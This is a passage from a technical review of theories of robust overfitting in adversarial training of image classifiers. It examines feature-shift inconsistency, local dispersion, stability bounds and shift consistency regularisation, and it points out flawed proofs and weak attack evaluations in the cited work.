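Smoothing raised accuracy under PGD in both cases without making either network more robust. The size of the effect on adversarial training is uncertain, since a later version of the experiment found a rise of little more than one point. Even the larger estimate, 5.8 points, is far below the 27 points that feature scattering lost. Ma and colleagues suggest that ordinary adversarial training limits the imbalance because its attacks push images towards particular wrong classes. Feature scattering doesn't target particular classes, which may be why smoothing does more harm there, but this experiment didn't test the combination.

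These results also weaken the evidence from the feature plots and training curves. PGD and CW both follow the misleading gradient, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The model classifies about a third of test images correctly under twenty-step PGD but not under AutoAttack. For those images, the feature shift was measured on a failed attack, and a successful one might have moved the features in another direction.

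### How much of the smaller gap is real

In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues report a robust generalisation gap of around 40% for plain adversarial training and around 20% for feature scattering, without naming the attack. If it was twenty-step PGD, adding these gaps to the published test accuracies gives robust training accuracies of about 85% and 90%. The two methods would then have similar robust accuracy on training images, and feature scattering's smaller gap would come almost entirely from its higher test accuracy.

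That advantage on test images disappears under AutoAttack. The gap also depends on how many training images AutoAttack would defeat, and Croce and Hein attacked only test images. But simple arithmetic limits the possibilities, starting from a robust test accuracy of 36.64%:

| Feature scattering's robust training accuracy under AutoAttack | Resulting gap |
|---|---|
| 90% | 53 points |
| 77% | 40 points |
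| 57% | 20 points |

For the gap to stay at 20 points, robust training accuracy would have to fall from about 90% to 57%. The gap would then be small because the network isn't very robust even on its training images. If training accuracy stayed above 57%, the gap would be wider, and above about 77% it would exceed the 40-point gap of plain adversarial training.

The entire 20-point advantage could be an artefact of weak attacks. Any advantage that remains under AutoAttack would reflect lower robustness on training images, since feature scattering is also less robust on test images. The slides therefore don't show that feature scattering carries robustness over to new images better than plain adversarial training.

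### Other measurements of latent geometry

Three other groups have measured how attacks change latent features. Their experiments help show what feature movement indicates about robustness, but none compares the features of attacked training images with those of attacked test images.

In the most recent study, *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST images. They trained three without attacks and the other 45 with one of three single-step attacks at one of five budgets. They compared clean and attacked versions of 1,000 test images by reducing the last hidden layer's 64 features to three dimensions. There they measured how far the attack moved each image, relative to the typical distance between two clean images. They also checked whether an attacked image's clean original was still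 among its ten nearest clean neighbours.

At some attack budgets, the defences ranked in opposite orders on robust accuracy and representational stability. One group of networks trained on an attack that Ismalej and colleagues call $\ell_\infty$. When each group was tested on the attack it had trained on, with a budget of 8/255, the $\ell_\infty$ group lost only 4.4 points of accuracy, while the FGSM group lost 10.5. But averaged over all three attacks, the features of the $\ell_\infty$ group moved furthest. At the largest budget, only 30% of that group's attacked images had their clean original among their ten nearest neighbours.

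Geometry and accuracy disagree mainly because the defended groups were tested with attacks of different strengths. The paper's $\ell_\infty$ attack divides the gradient by its largest entry, so most pixels change by much less than the budget allows, whereas FGSM changes more than half of the pixels by the full amount. At 8/255, the average change had a Euclidean length of 0.16 for the $\ell_\infty$ attack and 0.67 for FGSM. An undefended network lost 5.5 points of accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack and 23.2 under FGSM. When all three defended groups faced the same attack at this budget or above, the $\ell_\infty$ group was the weakest by accuracy as well as by geometry.

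They were still not proportional. The following results are for FGSM at the largest budget, 32/255:

| Training | Relative movement of features | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.414 | 3.8% |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack | 0.300 | 19.2% |
| FGSM | 0.206 | 53.3% |

The $\ell_\infty$ group achieved more than half of the FGSM group's reduction in movement but less than a third of its gain in accuracy. This fits the idea that the same movement does more damage when an image starts near the boundary. Repeating the measurements on the 1,000 training images would have directly tested whether training and test features diverge.

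Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2024), in *Not So Robust after All*, compared the features of clean and attacked versions of the same CIFAR-10 images. They used a form of canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of features in one set that correlate most strongly with combinations in the other. Adding the same vector to every attacked image's features wouldn't change these correlations, but an attack that moves different images differently can. This makes the measure more relevant to shift inconsistency than average movement is.

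These are the mean correlations under 100-step PGD:

| Network | $\ell_2$ attack, budget 0.25 | $\ell_\infty$ attack, budget 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.686 | 0.587 |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ | 0.981 | 0.751 |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.989 | 0.822 |

Adversarial training kept the features much more consistent, but $\ell_\infty$ attacks disturbed them more than $\ell_2$ attacks did, even in the network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Much of this difference may be because the $\ell_\infty$ attacks were larger. Changing all 3,072 input values by 0.025 gives a Euclidean change of 1.39, more than five times the $\ell_2$ budget. Garaev and colleagues make a similar calculation and argue that the usual budgets aren't comparable. Their results show that attacks can disturb features in an adversarially trained network, but not that they disturb test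 features more than training features.

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, a study first released in 2025, changed the geometry directly. They trained each hidden layer separately with the loss

$$\Big|\frac{d_F}{d_B}-\alpha\Big| + \beta\,L_{CE} ,$$

where $d_F$ and $d_B$ are the total squared distances between images of different classes and of the same class. The target ratio $\alpha$ controls how compact the classes are relative to their separation, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the cross-entropy loss $L_{CE}$. On MNIST and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, the resulting networks resisted FGSM and random noise better than a network with ordinary end-to-end training. In t-SNE plots, the classes stayed clustered under FGSM, although the boundaries between them became crowded.

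Ren and colleagues' experiment is closer to a causal test than a correlation is, because they set the geometry and then observed robustness. But they also replaced end-to-end training with layer-by-layer training, so the geometry wasn't the only difference. They compared clean features with attacked ones and didn't measure the gap between training and test data. FGSM is also a weak test of robustness, particularly for a new training method. Their results make it plausible that compact classes improve robustness, but don't show that consistent feature shifts do.

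### How to separate cause from correlation

A better test would use a network trained with standard adversarial training on one-hot labels, and attacks at least as strong as AutoAttack. It would estimate each class's mean feature shift under attack on one set of held-out images, then compare the shifts of training images and of a second held-out set, the control, with that mean. If the control's shifts were as inconsistent as those of the training images, the measure would reflect ordinary variety among images and couldn't explain a difference between training and test accuracy.

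The next step would be to exchange the shifts between training and test images. Because the final layer takes only a feature vector as input, one can add the shift of a training image to the clean features of a test image from the same class and check whether the final layer still classifies the result correctly. Suppose robust accuracy is 90% on training images and 70% on test images. If test images with training shifts reached 88%, the shifts would account for most of the gap, whereas a result of only 72% would mean that the clean features matter more.

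This also needs a control, because an attack tailors each shift to a particular image. Exchanging shifts among training images would show how much less damage a shift does when applied to a different image. Without that comparison, a rise from 70% to 88% could come from the mismatch between shift and image alone.

Even a clear result would only locate the gap within one trained network. Testing whether inconsistent shifts cause it would require changing them during training while leaving as much else as possible alone. For example, a penalty could pull together each class's mean shift on training images and its mean shift on a separate held-out set. The classifier would not otherwise train on the held-out images. One comparison network would instead get an equally strong penalty on the length of the shifts, which would make the features more stable without aligning the directions of the shifts.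 A second comparison network would get the first penalty, applied to randomly assigned groups instead of classes.

The networks should have similar loss on attacked training images, because a penalty can also shrink the gap just by keeping a network from fitting those images closely. The final tests would measure robust accuracy on a third set of images not used in training. If aligning the class shifts raised that accuracy more than either comparison penalty did, that would be good evidence that inconsistent shifts help cause the gap.

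## Dispersion of the perturbations themselves

Tian and Mao look for the cause of the gap in the attacked images rather than in their latent features. They find that late in adversarial training, attacked images become hard to learn from, even for a new network. They attribute this to the attack, which turns nearly identical inputs into increasingly different ones.

### Training fresh networks on attacked images

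The attacked images change as the network's weights change, and Tian and Mao call their distribution at a given moment the induced distribution. To find out how hard it is to learn, they repeated the same experiment at many points in a training run:

1. Save a checkpoint of the adversarially trained network.
2. Attack every training image and every test image with PGD, using the checkpoint's weights.
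3. Train a new network from random weights on the attacked training images, in the ordinary way, until it makes no training errors.
4. Measure its error on the attacked test images.

Dong, Liu and Shang had trained a new network on images attacked once, but didn't track the attack over the course of training. These are the new networks' test errors, averaged over five repetitions. Reduced ImageNet is a ten-class set that Tian and Mao assembled from ImageNet.

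| Dataset | Checkpoints compared | Test error at the earlier one | Test error at the later one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 and 120 | 3.6% | 23.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 and 120 | 19% | 48.99% |
| Reduced ImageNet | 20 and 60 | 21.65% | 38.52% |

In all three cases, the new networks' error rose as the adversarially trained network's robust generalisation gap widened. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network generalised well, and the new networks' error stayed low throughout.

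Tian and Mao also varied weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at every update. They compared CIFAR-10 runs with decay factors of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. Stronger decay gave a smaller robust gap, and new networks trained on the attacked images from the runs with stronger decay also had lower test error.

The exact size of the CIFAR-10 rise is uncertain. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, Tian (2025) reports two sets of results with a smaller network. In the first, test error is 4.13% on clean images, 11.38% on images attacked at epoch 80 and 24.89% on images attacked at epoch 200. In the second, it is 3.6% at epoch 80 and 27.68% at epoch 120. The epoch 80 figures differ, but in both sets the final error is around six times the error on clean images.

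The 3.6% error on attacked images is no higher than the error on clean ones. This may be due to label leaking, because PGD uses the correct label of every image it attacks, including the test images.

### A mismatch between the two attacked sets

Tian and Mao treat the attacked training and test images as independent samples from one distribution. This would be correct if the checkpoint were independent of both sets, but it was trained on the training images. By the end of training, its robust error under the same attack is nearly zero on the training images and about 44% on the test images.

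A new network is then trained on images where the attack failed and tested on many where it succeeded. This mismatch could raise its test error even if the induced distribution were no harder to learn than before.

The mismatch could also produce the correlation with the robust gap, which Tian and Mao find surprising because the new network starts from random weights. A wider gap means a larger difference between the attacks on the two sets. The difference would be small on MNIST, and stronger weight decay would reduce it.

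Splitting the training set in half would separate the two explanations. The adversarial network would be trained on one half, and its checkpoints would be used to attack the other half and the test set. The network would not have been trained on either of these sets, so the attack would affect both in the same way. If a new network trained on the attacked second half still did worse when the attack used later checkpoints, the induced distribution would have become harder to learn.

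### Local dispersion

In their own explanation, Tian and Mao model each image as an unseen "anchor" image plus a little random noise. If a training image and a test image share an anchor, and the attack moves both to nearly the same place, what a network learns from the first should carry over to the second.

Local dispersion measures how far apart they end up:

$$\tilde\gamma_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho,\rho'}\big\|Q_t(x+\rho)-Q_t(x+\rho')\big\|_2^2 .$$

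Here $Q_t(x+\rho)$ is the image that PGD produces from the starting point $x+\rho$ using the weights at checkpoint $t$. The starting offsets $\rho$ and $\rho'$ are independent random points within the budget. The result equals twice the variance of the attacked image, summed over its input values.

If the attack raises a pixel value by 8 levels from half of the starting points and lowers it by 8 from the other half, two runs differ by 16 half the time and agree otherwise. The local dispersion is then half of 16², or 128. If the attack raised the value by 8 from every starting point, the dispersion would be 0.

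Tian and Mao estimated this quantity from 250 pairs of starting points for each test image. Average dispersion rose during training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Reduced ImageNet, along with the new networks' test error, but it fell on MNIST. Tian later replaced the uniform starting noise with Gaussian noise of three different sizes. The CIFAR-10 curves had much the same shape at all three sizes, but the values ranged from about 0.12 to 0.22 with the smallest noise and from about 1.1 to 1.3 with the largest.

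The anchor model describes photographs only loosely. Two images that share an anchor can differ by at most 16 levels in each of their 3,072 values. Few test images are that close to a training image, so pairs that share an anchor must be rare. Dispersion might still reflect a broader property, such as how irregular the loss is around each image, but the argument about shared anchors doesn't cover that.

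### What Theorem 5.1 allows

Their Theorem 5.1 turns the idea into a bound. Let $f$ be a loss that never exceeds $B$ and that changes by at most $\beta$ times the Euclidean distance an image moves. Then, with probability at least $1-\tau$ over $m$ independent attacked examples, the gap between the average of $f$ on those examples and its expected value satisfies

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \frac{2}{\sqrt m}\Big[\,\beta\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\tilde\gamma_t} \;+\; \beta\,\epsilon\sqrt d \;+\; B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln(1/\tau)}\Big)\Big].$$

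For CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072, $\epsilon$ is 8/255 and $m$ is 50,000, so the factor in front of the brackets is about 0.009. The sizes of the terms below include this factor. Two attacked versions of an image are at most $2\epsilon\sqrt d$, or 3.48, apart, so the dispersion term is at most $0.031\beta$. They can't be that far apart in every pair of runs, because the variance of each input value is at most $\epsilon^2$. This lowers the limit to $0.022\beta$.

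| Term | Size on CIFAR-10 | Changes during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 0 to $0.022\beta$ | Yes |
| Perturbation size | $0.016\beta$ | Only through $\beta$ |
| Sampling, at $\tau=0.05$ | $0.020B$ | No |

The measured rise in dispersion is too small for this bound to explain the rise in error. The largest proportional increase of Tian's three, from 0.12 to 0.22, adds only $0.0011\beta$ to the first term. For that to add 20 percentage points, $\beta$ would have to be about 180. The second term would then be 2.8, which would make the bound uninformative, because a gap between error rates can't exceed 1.

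The theorem also applies only to a function $f$ chosen before the sample is drawn, whereas the new network in the experiment learns from the sample. Dispersion is irrelevant for such a fixed function, because Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the gap to about $0.006B$ at the same confidence without any smoothness condition. This limit is less than a third of the theorem's last term alone.

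Tian's thesis addresses this with a version that covers every function in a class at once, including whichever one training selects. *Adversarial Training May Induce Deteriorating Distributions* (Tian and Mao, 2025) also presents a bound based on local dispersion as the explanation for its experiments. But the proof in the thesis contains an error. After randomly flipping the sign of each example's contribution, a common technique, the proof should take the worst function for each pattern of signs and then average over the patterns. Instead, it averages first and then takes the worst function, which can give a much smaller number.

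A memorisation example like the one against Zhang and colleagues' theorem shows that the stronger result is false. Suppose there are ten million equally likely anchor images, each at least 20 from every other in Euclidean distance. Noise and attack, each within the usual budget, together move an image by less than 3.5. For any 50,000 training images, there is a function whose loss is 0 around those images and 1 around all the others. The loss can rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of at least 13, so $\beta$ can be below 0.08. The thesis's bound on the expected worst gap is then below 0.02, while the true value is at least 0.995.

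A correct bound would need a term for how many patterns the class of functions can fit. Without a restriction on that number, memorisation is always possible, though Tian presents the lack of one as an advantage. The correlation between dispersion and test error has therefore been observed but not supported by a theorem.

### Smaller perturbations in more directions

Tian and Mao found that, as dispersion rose during training, the average Euclidean distance between an attacked image and its clean original fell on all four datasets. The angle between perturbations of the same image widened.

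Perturbations can become more dispersed even as they shrink, if the angles between them widen. Two perturbations of length 10 at an angle of 30 degrees end 5.2 apart. If they shrink to length 8 and the angle widens to 60 degrees, they end 8 apart.

The text describes the angle between perturbations, but the printed formula uses the attacked images. The two angles can be very different. Suppose an image has only two pixels, both with value 120. If one run raises the first pixel by 8 and another raises the second by 8, the perturbations are at 90 degrees to each other, but the attacked images are less than 4 degrees apart. On MNIST the measured angle grew while dispersion fell, which fits the angle between perturbations better.

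Tian and Mao call the average distance from the original a "bias" and local dispersion a "variance", and conclude that variance rather than bias matters for robust overfitting. The results on MNIST partly support this: distance fell, as it did on CIFAR-10, but dispersion also fell and robust overfitting didn't occur. Angular spread is a worse indicator of robust overfitting than local dispersion, because it grew on MNIST as well.

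Their "bias" isn't quite the statistical one, however. For a perturbation $\Delta$ of one image from random starting points,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\Delta\|^2 = \|\mathbb{E}\Delta\|^2 + \tfrac12\tilde\gamma_t .$$

The average size on the left already includes the variance. Bias usually means $\|\mathbb{E}\Delta\|$, the length of the average perturbation. If the left side falls while dispersion rises, that length must fall too. The perturbations of each image then have less of a common direction, a change that Tian and Mao didn't measure separately.

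They suspect the decision boundary is responsible. Against a linear classifier, every perturbation of an image points the same way. If the boundary bends more sharply as the network memorises its training images, nearby starting points can lead the attack in different directions. The sharper bending may also make PGD end closer to the original image, because a gradient that keeps changing sign moves a pixel value back and forth instead of pushing it to the edge of the budget. Tian lists the cause of rising dispersion as an open question.

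### Stability when one training example changes

Another line of theory concerns how much a trained network depends on any single training example. A training algorithm is uniformly stable if any two training sets of $n$ examples that differ in only one example lead to almost the same loss on every input. Its expected generalisation gap is then no larger than the largest such difference in loss.

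Adversarial training makes stability harder to achieve. Once the two networks' weights differ slightly, an attack can perturb the same image differently for each network, even when both training sets contain that image. The networks then learn from different inputs, and their weights can diverge further. *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* attributes this instability to the attacked loss not being differentiable everywhere, and proposes injecting noise to reduce it.

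*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) puts a number on the drift. It allows the gradients of the attacked loss at two settings of the weights to differ by a fixed amount $\eta$, however close the settings are. With a learning rate of $\alpha$, each update can then add up to $\alpha\eta$ to the distance between the networks. For a convex loss and a small enough learning rate, the gap after $T$ updates is at most

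$$\alpha L T\left(\eta + \frac{2L}{n}\right),$$

where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights. The second part comes from the one example that differs, and it shrinks as the training set grows. The first part doesn't, because $\eta$ is proportional to the attack budget and independent of $n$. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) keeps the same extra $\alpha\eta$ per update in a version that takes the data distribution into account.

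*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) extends the approach to several learners that train together, again with convex losses. Its bound grows with the budget and with the sum of the learning rates over all updates. Longer training therefore weakens the guarantee, which resembles robust overfitting, but the timing does not match under the usual schedule. With a learning rate of 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50, about 95% of the sum accumulates before the first cut. In the run by Rice and colleagues, the lasting rise in robust test error began only after that cut.

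Other researchers who study stability look for algorithms that depend less on single examples. *Free* adversarial training updates the perturbations and the weights at the same time instead of completing an attack before each weight update. *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (2024) gives bounds that suggest a smaller gap for this method. In *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues start from the finding that adversarial training with ordinary gradient updates isn't uniformly stable, and design algorithms that are.

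### The sign function in PGD

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, argue that the earlier constant $\eta$ hides the difference between one attack and another. They replace it with expansiveness, the largest ratio between the change in an attacked image and the change in the weights that caused it, ignoring weight changes below a threshold $c$. If the attack used in training has expansiveness $q$, the expected distance between the two networks' weights is at most

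$$\frac{2L}{nb}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(2+\frac{q\,\Gamma}{b}\right)^t .$$

Here $b$ and $\Gamma$ limit how fast the gradient used for weight updates changes with the weights and with the input. For fixed $q$, the bound falls as $1/n$, an improvement on the earlier result, but it grows exponentially with the number of updates. Even with no attack ($q=0$), the terms in the sum double with each update. The sum passes 50,000 at $T=15$, which cancels the benefit of 50,000 training images, and a full CIFAR-10 run takes tens of thousands of updates. The sum grows much more slowly for convex losses, but the loss of a deep network isn't convex in its weights.

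PGD is a difficult case because it uses only the sign of each gradient. A tiny change in the weights can turn a gradient of +0.0001 into −0.0001, which reverses a full step. When the test also uses this attack, Tian and Mao's bound on the gap no longer shrinks to zero with more data. They note that such an upper bound doesn't prove that generalisation must be poor.

They tested the idea by replacing the sign with $\tanh(\gamma g)$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\gamma$ sets how closely the curve approximates the sign function. Smaller values of $\gamma$ gave smaller gaps. With $\gamma=100{,}000$, test error under the training attack rose late in the run, as it does with ordinary PGD, but with $\gamma=10$ it didn't.

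But lowering $\gamma$ also weakens the attack. If a pixel's gradient is 0.003 and a full step is 2 levels, PGD with the sign function reaches the limit of 8 levels in four steps. With $\gamma=10$, each step is 0.06 levels, so ten steps move the pixel by about 0.6. The networks trained with lower $\gamma$ were still vulnerable to ordinary PGD, even on their training images. Training with small perturbation budgets is known to cause little robust overfitting, so weaker training attacks could explain the smaller gaps even if expansiveness plays no role.

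The same objection applies to a second experiment, in which they replaced the sign with steps that are optimal under other norms. The norms range from $p=1$ to $p=\infty$, where the optimal step is the sign function again. Gaps grew with $p$ and exceeded 30 points for nearly all versions with $p \geq 1.3$. But at $p=1$ each step changes only one input value, so a ten-step attack changes at most 10 of the 3,072. Ordinary PGD was again the strongest attack in the family.

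Clean test error also fell as $\gamma$ decreased. Tian and Mao infer that the sign function may cause the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training. But training on weaker attacks is closer to ordinary training, so clean accuracy should improve anyway. A fairer test would compare smooth and sign-based attacks that raise the loss on training images by the same amount.

### Dispersion in pixels and inconsistency in features

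Local dispersion, expansiveness and Zhang and colleagues' shift inconsistency all describe how variable an attack is, but each varies something different.

| Quantity | What varies | Where the spread is measured |
|---|---|---|
| Local dispersion | The starting point near one image | Input values |
| Expansiveness | The network's weights | Input values |
| Shift inconsistency | The image within a class | Latent features |

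Tian suggests that dispersion and expansiveness may be mathematically related, but leaves the relation for future work.

Low local dispersion doesn't imply low shift inconsistency. Suppose an attack produces the same adversarial example for an image from every starting point, so local dispersion is 0. The attack may still raise a feature by 1 for half of the cat images and lower it by 1 for the other half. The mean shift for the class is then 0, and the shift inconsistency is 1.

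Low inconsistency also does not imply low dispersion. Suppose a network's only feature is the smaller of two pixel values, both 120 in every image of a class, and the attack is meant to lower that feature. If PGD starts at (125, 118), it lowers the second value to 112 and leaves the first at 125. If it starts at (118, 125), it lowers the first value to 112 and leaves the second at 125. The attacked images differ, so dispersion is positive, but the feature falls from 120 to 112 both times, so inconsistency is 0.

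There is a partial link when the attack starts at random. An image then has many possible feature shifts, and the expected inconsistency is the sum of two parts: the variance among one image's own shifts, averaged over images, and the variation between the average shifts of different images. If moving an attacked image by a distance $r$ within the budget changes its features by at most $cr$, the first part is at most

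$$\frac{c^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\tilde\gamma_t ,$$

with the average taken over the same images. Low dispersion therefore limits the variation caused by random starts, provided that $c$ isn't too large. It places no limit on the variation between images, such as a sleeping cat and a running one.

A rise in dispersion during training therefore can't confirm Zhang and colleagues' account, nor can a rise in shift inconsistency confirm Tian and Mao's. Tian and Mao measured dispersion only on test images. Measuring it on training images too would show whether dispersion rises equally for images the network has memorised, or mainly for those it has never seen.

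## Shift consistency regularisation

Zhang and colleagues turned their theory into a training method, shift consistency regularisation (SCR), which adds shift inconsistency to the loss as a penalty. SCR can be combined with any form of adversarial training. They tested it mainly with feature scattering, a combination they call FS-SCR. FS-SCR was more accurate than feature scattering alone under nearly every attack in their tables. But the same kinds of attack had overestimated the robustness of feature scattering, and several of the results suggest that they overestimate the robustness of FS-SCR too.

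### The algorithm

SCR replaces the unknown class mean shift with a running estimate $\mu_i$ for each class $i$, which starts at random values. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of $n$ labelled images and perturb each at random within the budget.
2. Attack the classification loss. For $c_1$ steps, update each image by
$$x_j^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_j^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x_j^t, y_j;\theta)\big),$$
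where $\Pi$ returns the image to the allowed budget. Call the result $x_j^{adv}$.
3. Attack the features. For $c_2$ steps, push each image's feature shift away from the mean of its class:
$$x_j^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_j^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \|f_\theta(x_j^t)-f_\theta(x_j)-\mu_i\|_2^2\big).$$
Call the result $x_j^{st}$.
4. Take one gradient step on the weights to lower
$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} L(x_j^{adv},y_j;\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j\in N_i}\|f_\theta(x_j^{st})-f_\theta(x_j)-\mu_i\|_2^2 .$$
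5. Move each $\mu_i$ towards the average shift of the images from step 3:
$$\mu_i \leftarrow \beta\mu_i + (1-\beta)\frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i}\big(f_\theta(x_j^{st})-f_\theta(x_j)\big).$$

The images from the second attack are used only in the penalty, so the network is never trained to classify them. Zhang and colleagues added this attack because penalising the shifts from only one attack might leave the network inconsistent under others.

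The weight $\lambda$ is 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 0.0001 on CIFAR-100. The second attack takes three steps of 4/255. In FS-SCR, a single feature-scattering step of 8/255 replaces the first attack. The main text gives no value for $\beta$.

The running mean matters most on CIFAR-100. In a batch of 128 images from 100 classes, each class has 1.3 images on average, and more than a quarter of the classes have none. A class's average over one batch would therefore be very noisy.

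### One update by hand

Suppose there is one class and one latent feature, $f(x)=wx$, with $w=2$. The feature is also the margin, so the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-wx})$. The batch has two images, $x=3$ and $x=4$, and the attack budget is 1. The second attack takes three steps of 0.5. Let $\mu=0.5$, $\beta=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.01$.

The first attack lowers both inputs by 1, so the features fall from 6 and 8 to 4 and 6. The gradients of the classification loss with respect to $w$ are −0.036 and −0.007, which add up to −0.043. Increasing $w$ therefore lowers this loss.

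The result of the second attack depends on where it starts. If the first image starts at +0.4, its feature shift is 0.8, which is above the mean of 0.5, so the attack raises the input to the limit of +1, where the shift is +2. If the second image starts at −0.2, its shift is −0.4, which is below the mean, so the attack lowers the input to −1, where the shift is −2.

The two shifts are 1.5 and 2.5 away from the mean, so the average squared distance is 4.25. Its gradient with respect to $w$ is 4, or 0.04 after multiplying by $\lambda$, which cancels about nine tenths of the classification gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ rises to 2.0003, compared with 2.0043 without the penalty. The average of the two shifts is 0, so $\mu$ drops from 0.5 to 0.45.

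### What the penalty measures

Because SCR uses the training mean in place of the class mean, it penalises only the spread of the training shifts and ignores the offset. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues describe this substitution as approximating the test shift by the average training shift. But they attribute the gap to a difference between training and test shifts, and this approximation treats that difference as negligible.

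The second attack changes the penalty further. In the example above, both images respond to attacks identically: the first attack moves both features by −2, so the shift inconsistency under that attack is 0. The penalty is still 4.25 because the second attack pushes each image away from the mean, on whichever side it starts.

Leaving an image unchanged is an allowed perturbation, and it gives a shift of zero. For a given image, let $r$ be the largest distance from $\mu_i$ of any shift an attack can produce. Then zero is also within $r$ of $\mu_i$, so no allowed attack can move that image's features by more than $2r$. If the second attack finds the true worst case, a small penalty means that attacks can move the features only slightly.

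SCR is closer to a penalty on how far attacks can move features than to one on how much the directions of those shifts vary, although Zhang and colleagues present it as steering the features of a class in a common direction. The worst-case penalty remains large even if every shift in a class has the same direction. For example, if attacks can shift a feature by anything from 0 to 10 for every image in a class, the best choice of $\mu_i$ is 5, and the penalty is still 25.

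This suggests why SCR might help on test data despite ignoring the offset. An attack that can't move an image's features far can carry them across the decision boundary only if they start near it. But SCR enforces this stability only around training images, and a large network could keep its features stable only there. SCR therefore still faces the original problem of generalising to new images.

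SCR might also help by keeping the network from fitting its attacked training images too closely, as in the example, where the penalty cancelled most of the update. Close fitting accompanies the late loss of robustness, and other penalties reduce that loss without using feature shifts. Neither this explanation nor the previous one requires accurate class means. Training a network with every $\mu_i$ fixed at zero would show whether the means contribute anything.

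A network can also lower the penalty without becoming more stable by shrinking its latent features and scaling up the final layer to compensate. Weight decay limits this by discouraging very large final weights, but doesn't prevent it entirely.

### Reported results

These are the accuracies (%) of feature scattering (FS) with and without SCR at a budget of 8/255. The number after each attack is its step count.

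| Dataset | Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW-20 | CW-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FS | 90.00 | 78.40 | 70.50 | 68.60 | 62.40 | 60.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | FS-SCR | 92.70 | 89.87 | 76.45 | 67.79 | 75.42 | 69.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | FS | 73.90 | 61.00 | 47.20 | 46.20 | 34.60 | 30.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | FS-SCR | 74.20 | 72.19 | 48.87 | 47.34 | 38.90 | 33.60 |
| SVHN | FS | 96.20 | 83.50 | 62.90 | 52.00 | 61.30 | 50.80 |
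| SVHN | FS-SCR | 96.60 | 92.52 | 70.24 | 60.72 | 64.62 | 54.90 |

SCR raised accuracy in every test except 100-step PGD on CIFAR-10. The gains were smallest on CIFAR-100, where $\lambda$ was a hundred times smaller. Clean accuracy also rose on all three datasets.

Zhang and colleagues also found that FS-SCR had a smaller excess accuracy gap and less shift inconsistency than feature scattering throughout the plotted part of training. In their t-SNE plots, the attacked training and test features overlapped more. The lower inconsistency is unsurprising because SCR trains the network to reduce it, and smaller features would also lower it. Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy gap with 20-step attacks, so the reliability of the improvement depends on those attacks.

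Plain adversarial training and TRADES are better test cases for SCR, because AutoAttack lowered their accuracy much less than that of feature scattering. Zhang and colleagues show the main results for these two in bar charts, but give numbers for attacks that raise a weighted sum of the classification loss and the SCR penalty. With plain adversarial training as the base, accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 56.5% to 58.2% under 20-step PGD, depending on the weight of the penalty, and fell as low as 54.9% under 20-step CW. With TRADES as the base, the lowest accuracy was 58.2% under PGD and 56.3% under CW.

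Their table lists plain adversarial training at 44.9% under 20-step PGD, so SCR appears to add at least 11 points. But Zhang and Wang had published the same baseline figure two years earlier, and the baseline and SCR networks may have had different training schedules. The schedule matters because early stopping alone can produce a gain this large. The early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues kept 57.00% accuracy under Croce and Hein's cross-entropy attack and 53.42% under AutoAttack.

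Zhang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with this base and cut the learning rate at epoch 60, which left 40 epochs for robustness to decline. SCR may have done little more than prevent that decline. A fair comparison would use each method's best checkpoint, chosen on separate validation images.

### Signs that the attacks were too weak

On CIFAR-10, FS-SCR's accuracy kept falling as the attack took more steps. RST-AWP, included for comparison, uses extra unlabelled images and perturbs the weights during training.

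| Method | PGD-20 | PGD-40 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 44.90% | 44.80% | 44.80% |
| RST-AWP | 63.73% | – | 63.58% |
| Feature scattering | 70.50% | 70.30% | 68.60% |
| FS-SCR | 76.45% | 71.60% | 67.79% |

SCR's advantage over feature scattering shrinks from 6 points at 20 PGD steps to 1.3 at 40, and disappears at 100. FS-SCR loses 3.8 points between 40 and 100 steps, so PGD could probably push its accuracy below 67.79%. On SVHN, both methods lose about 10 points between 20 and 100 steps, so this drop isn't specific to SCR.

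Even a stable result at 100 steps would prove little. Feature scattering's accuracy was nearly stable too, yet it collapsed under AutoAttack.

The FGSM results are also suspicious. FGSM lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy of FS-SCR by less than 3 points, while 100-step PGD lowered it by 25. The FGSM drop was about 11% of the PGD drop, compared with 75% for plain adversarial training. For FS-SCR, the gradient at the clean image is a poor predictor of where the loss is high within the budget. The network trains on images perturbed by a single step of the same size, so it may have learned to resist such steps in particular.

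### Attacks that include the regulariser

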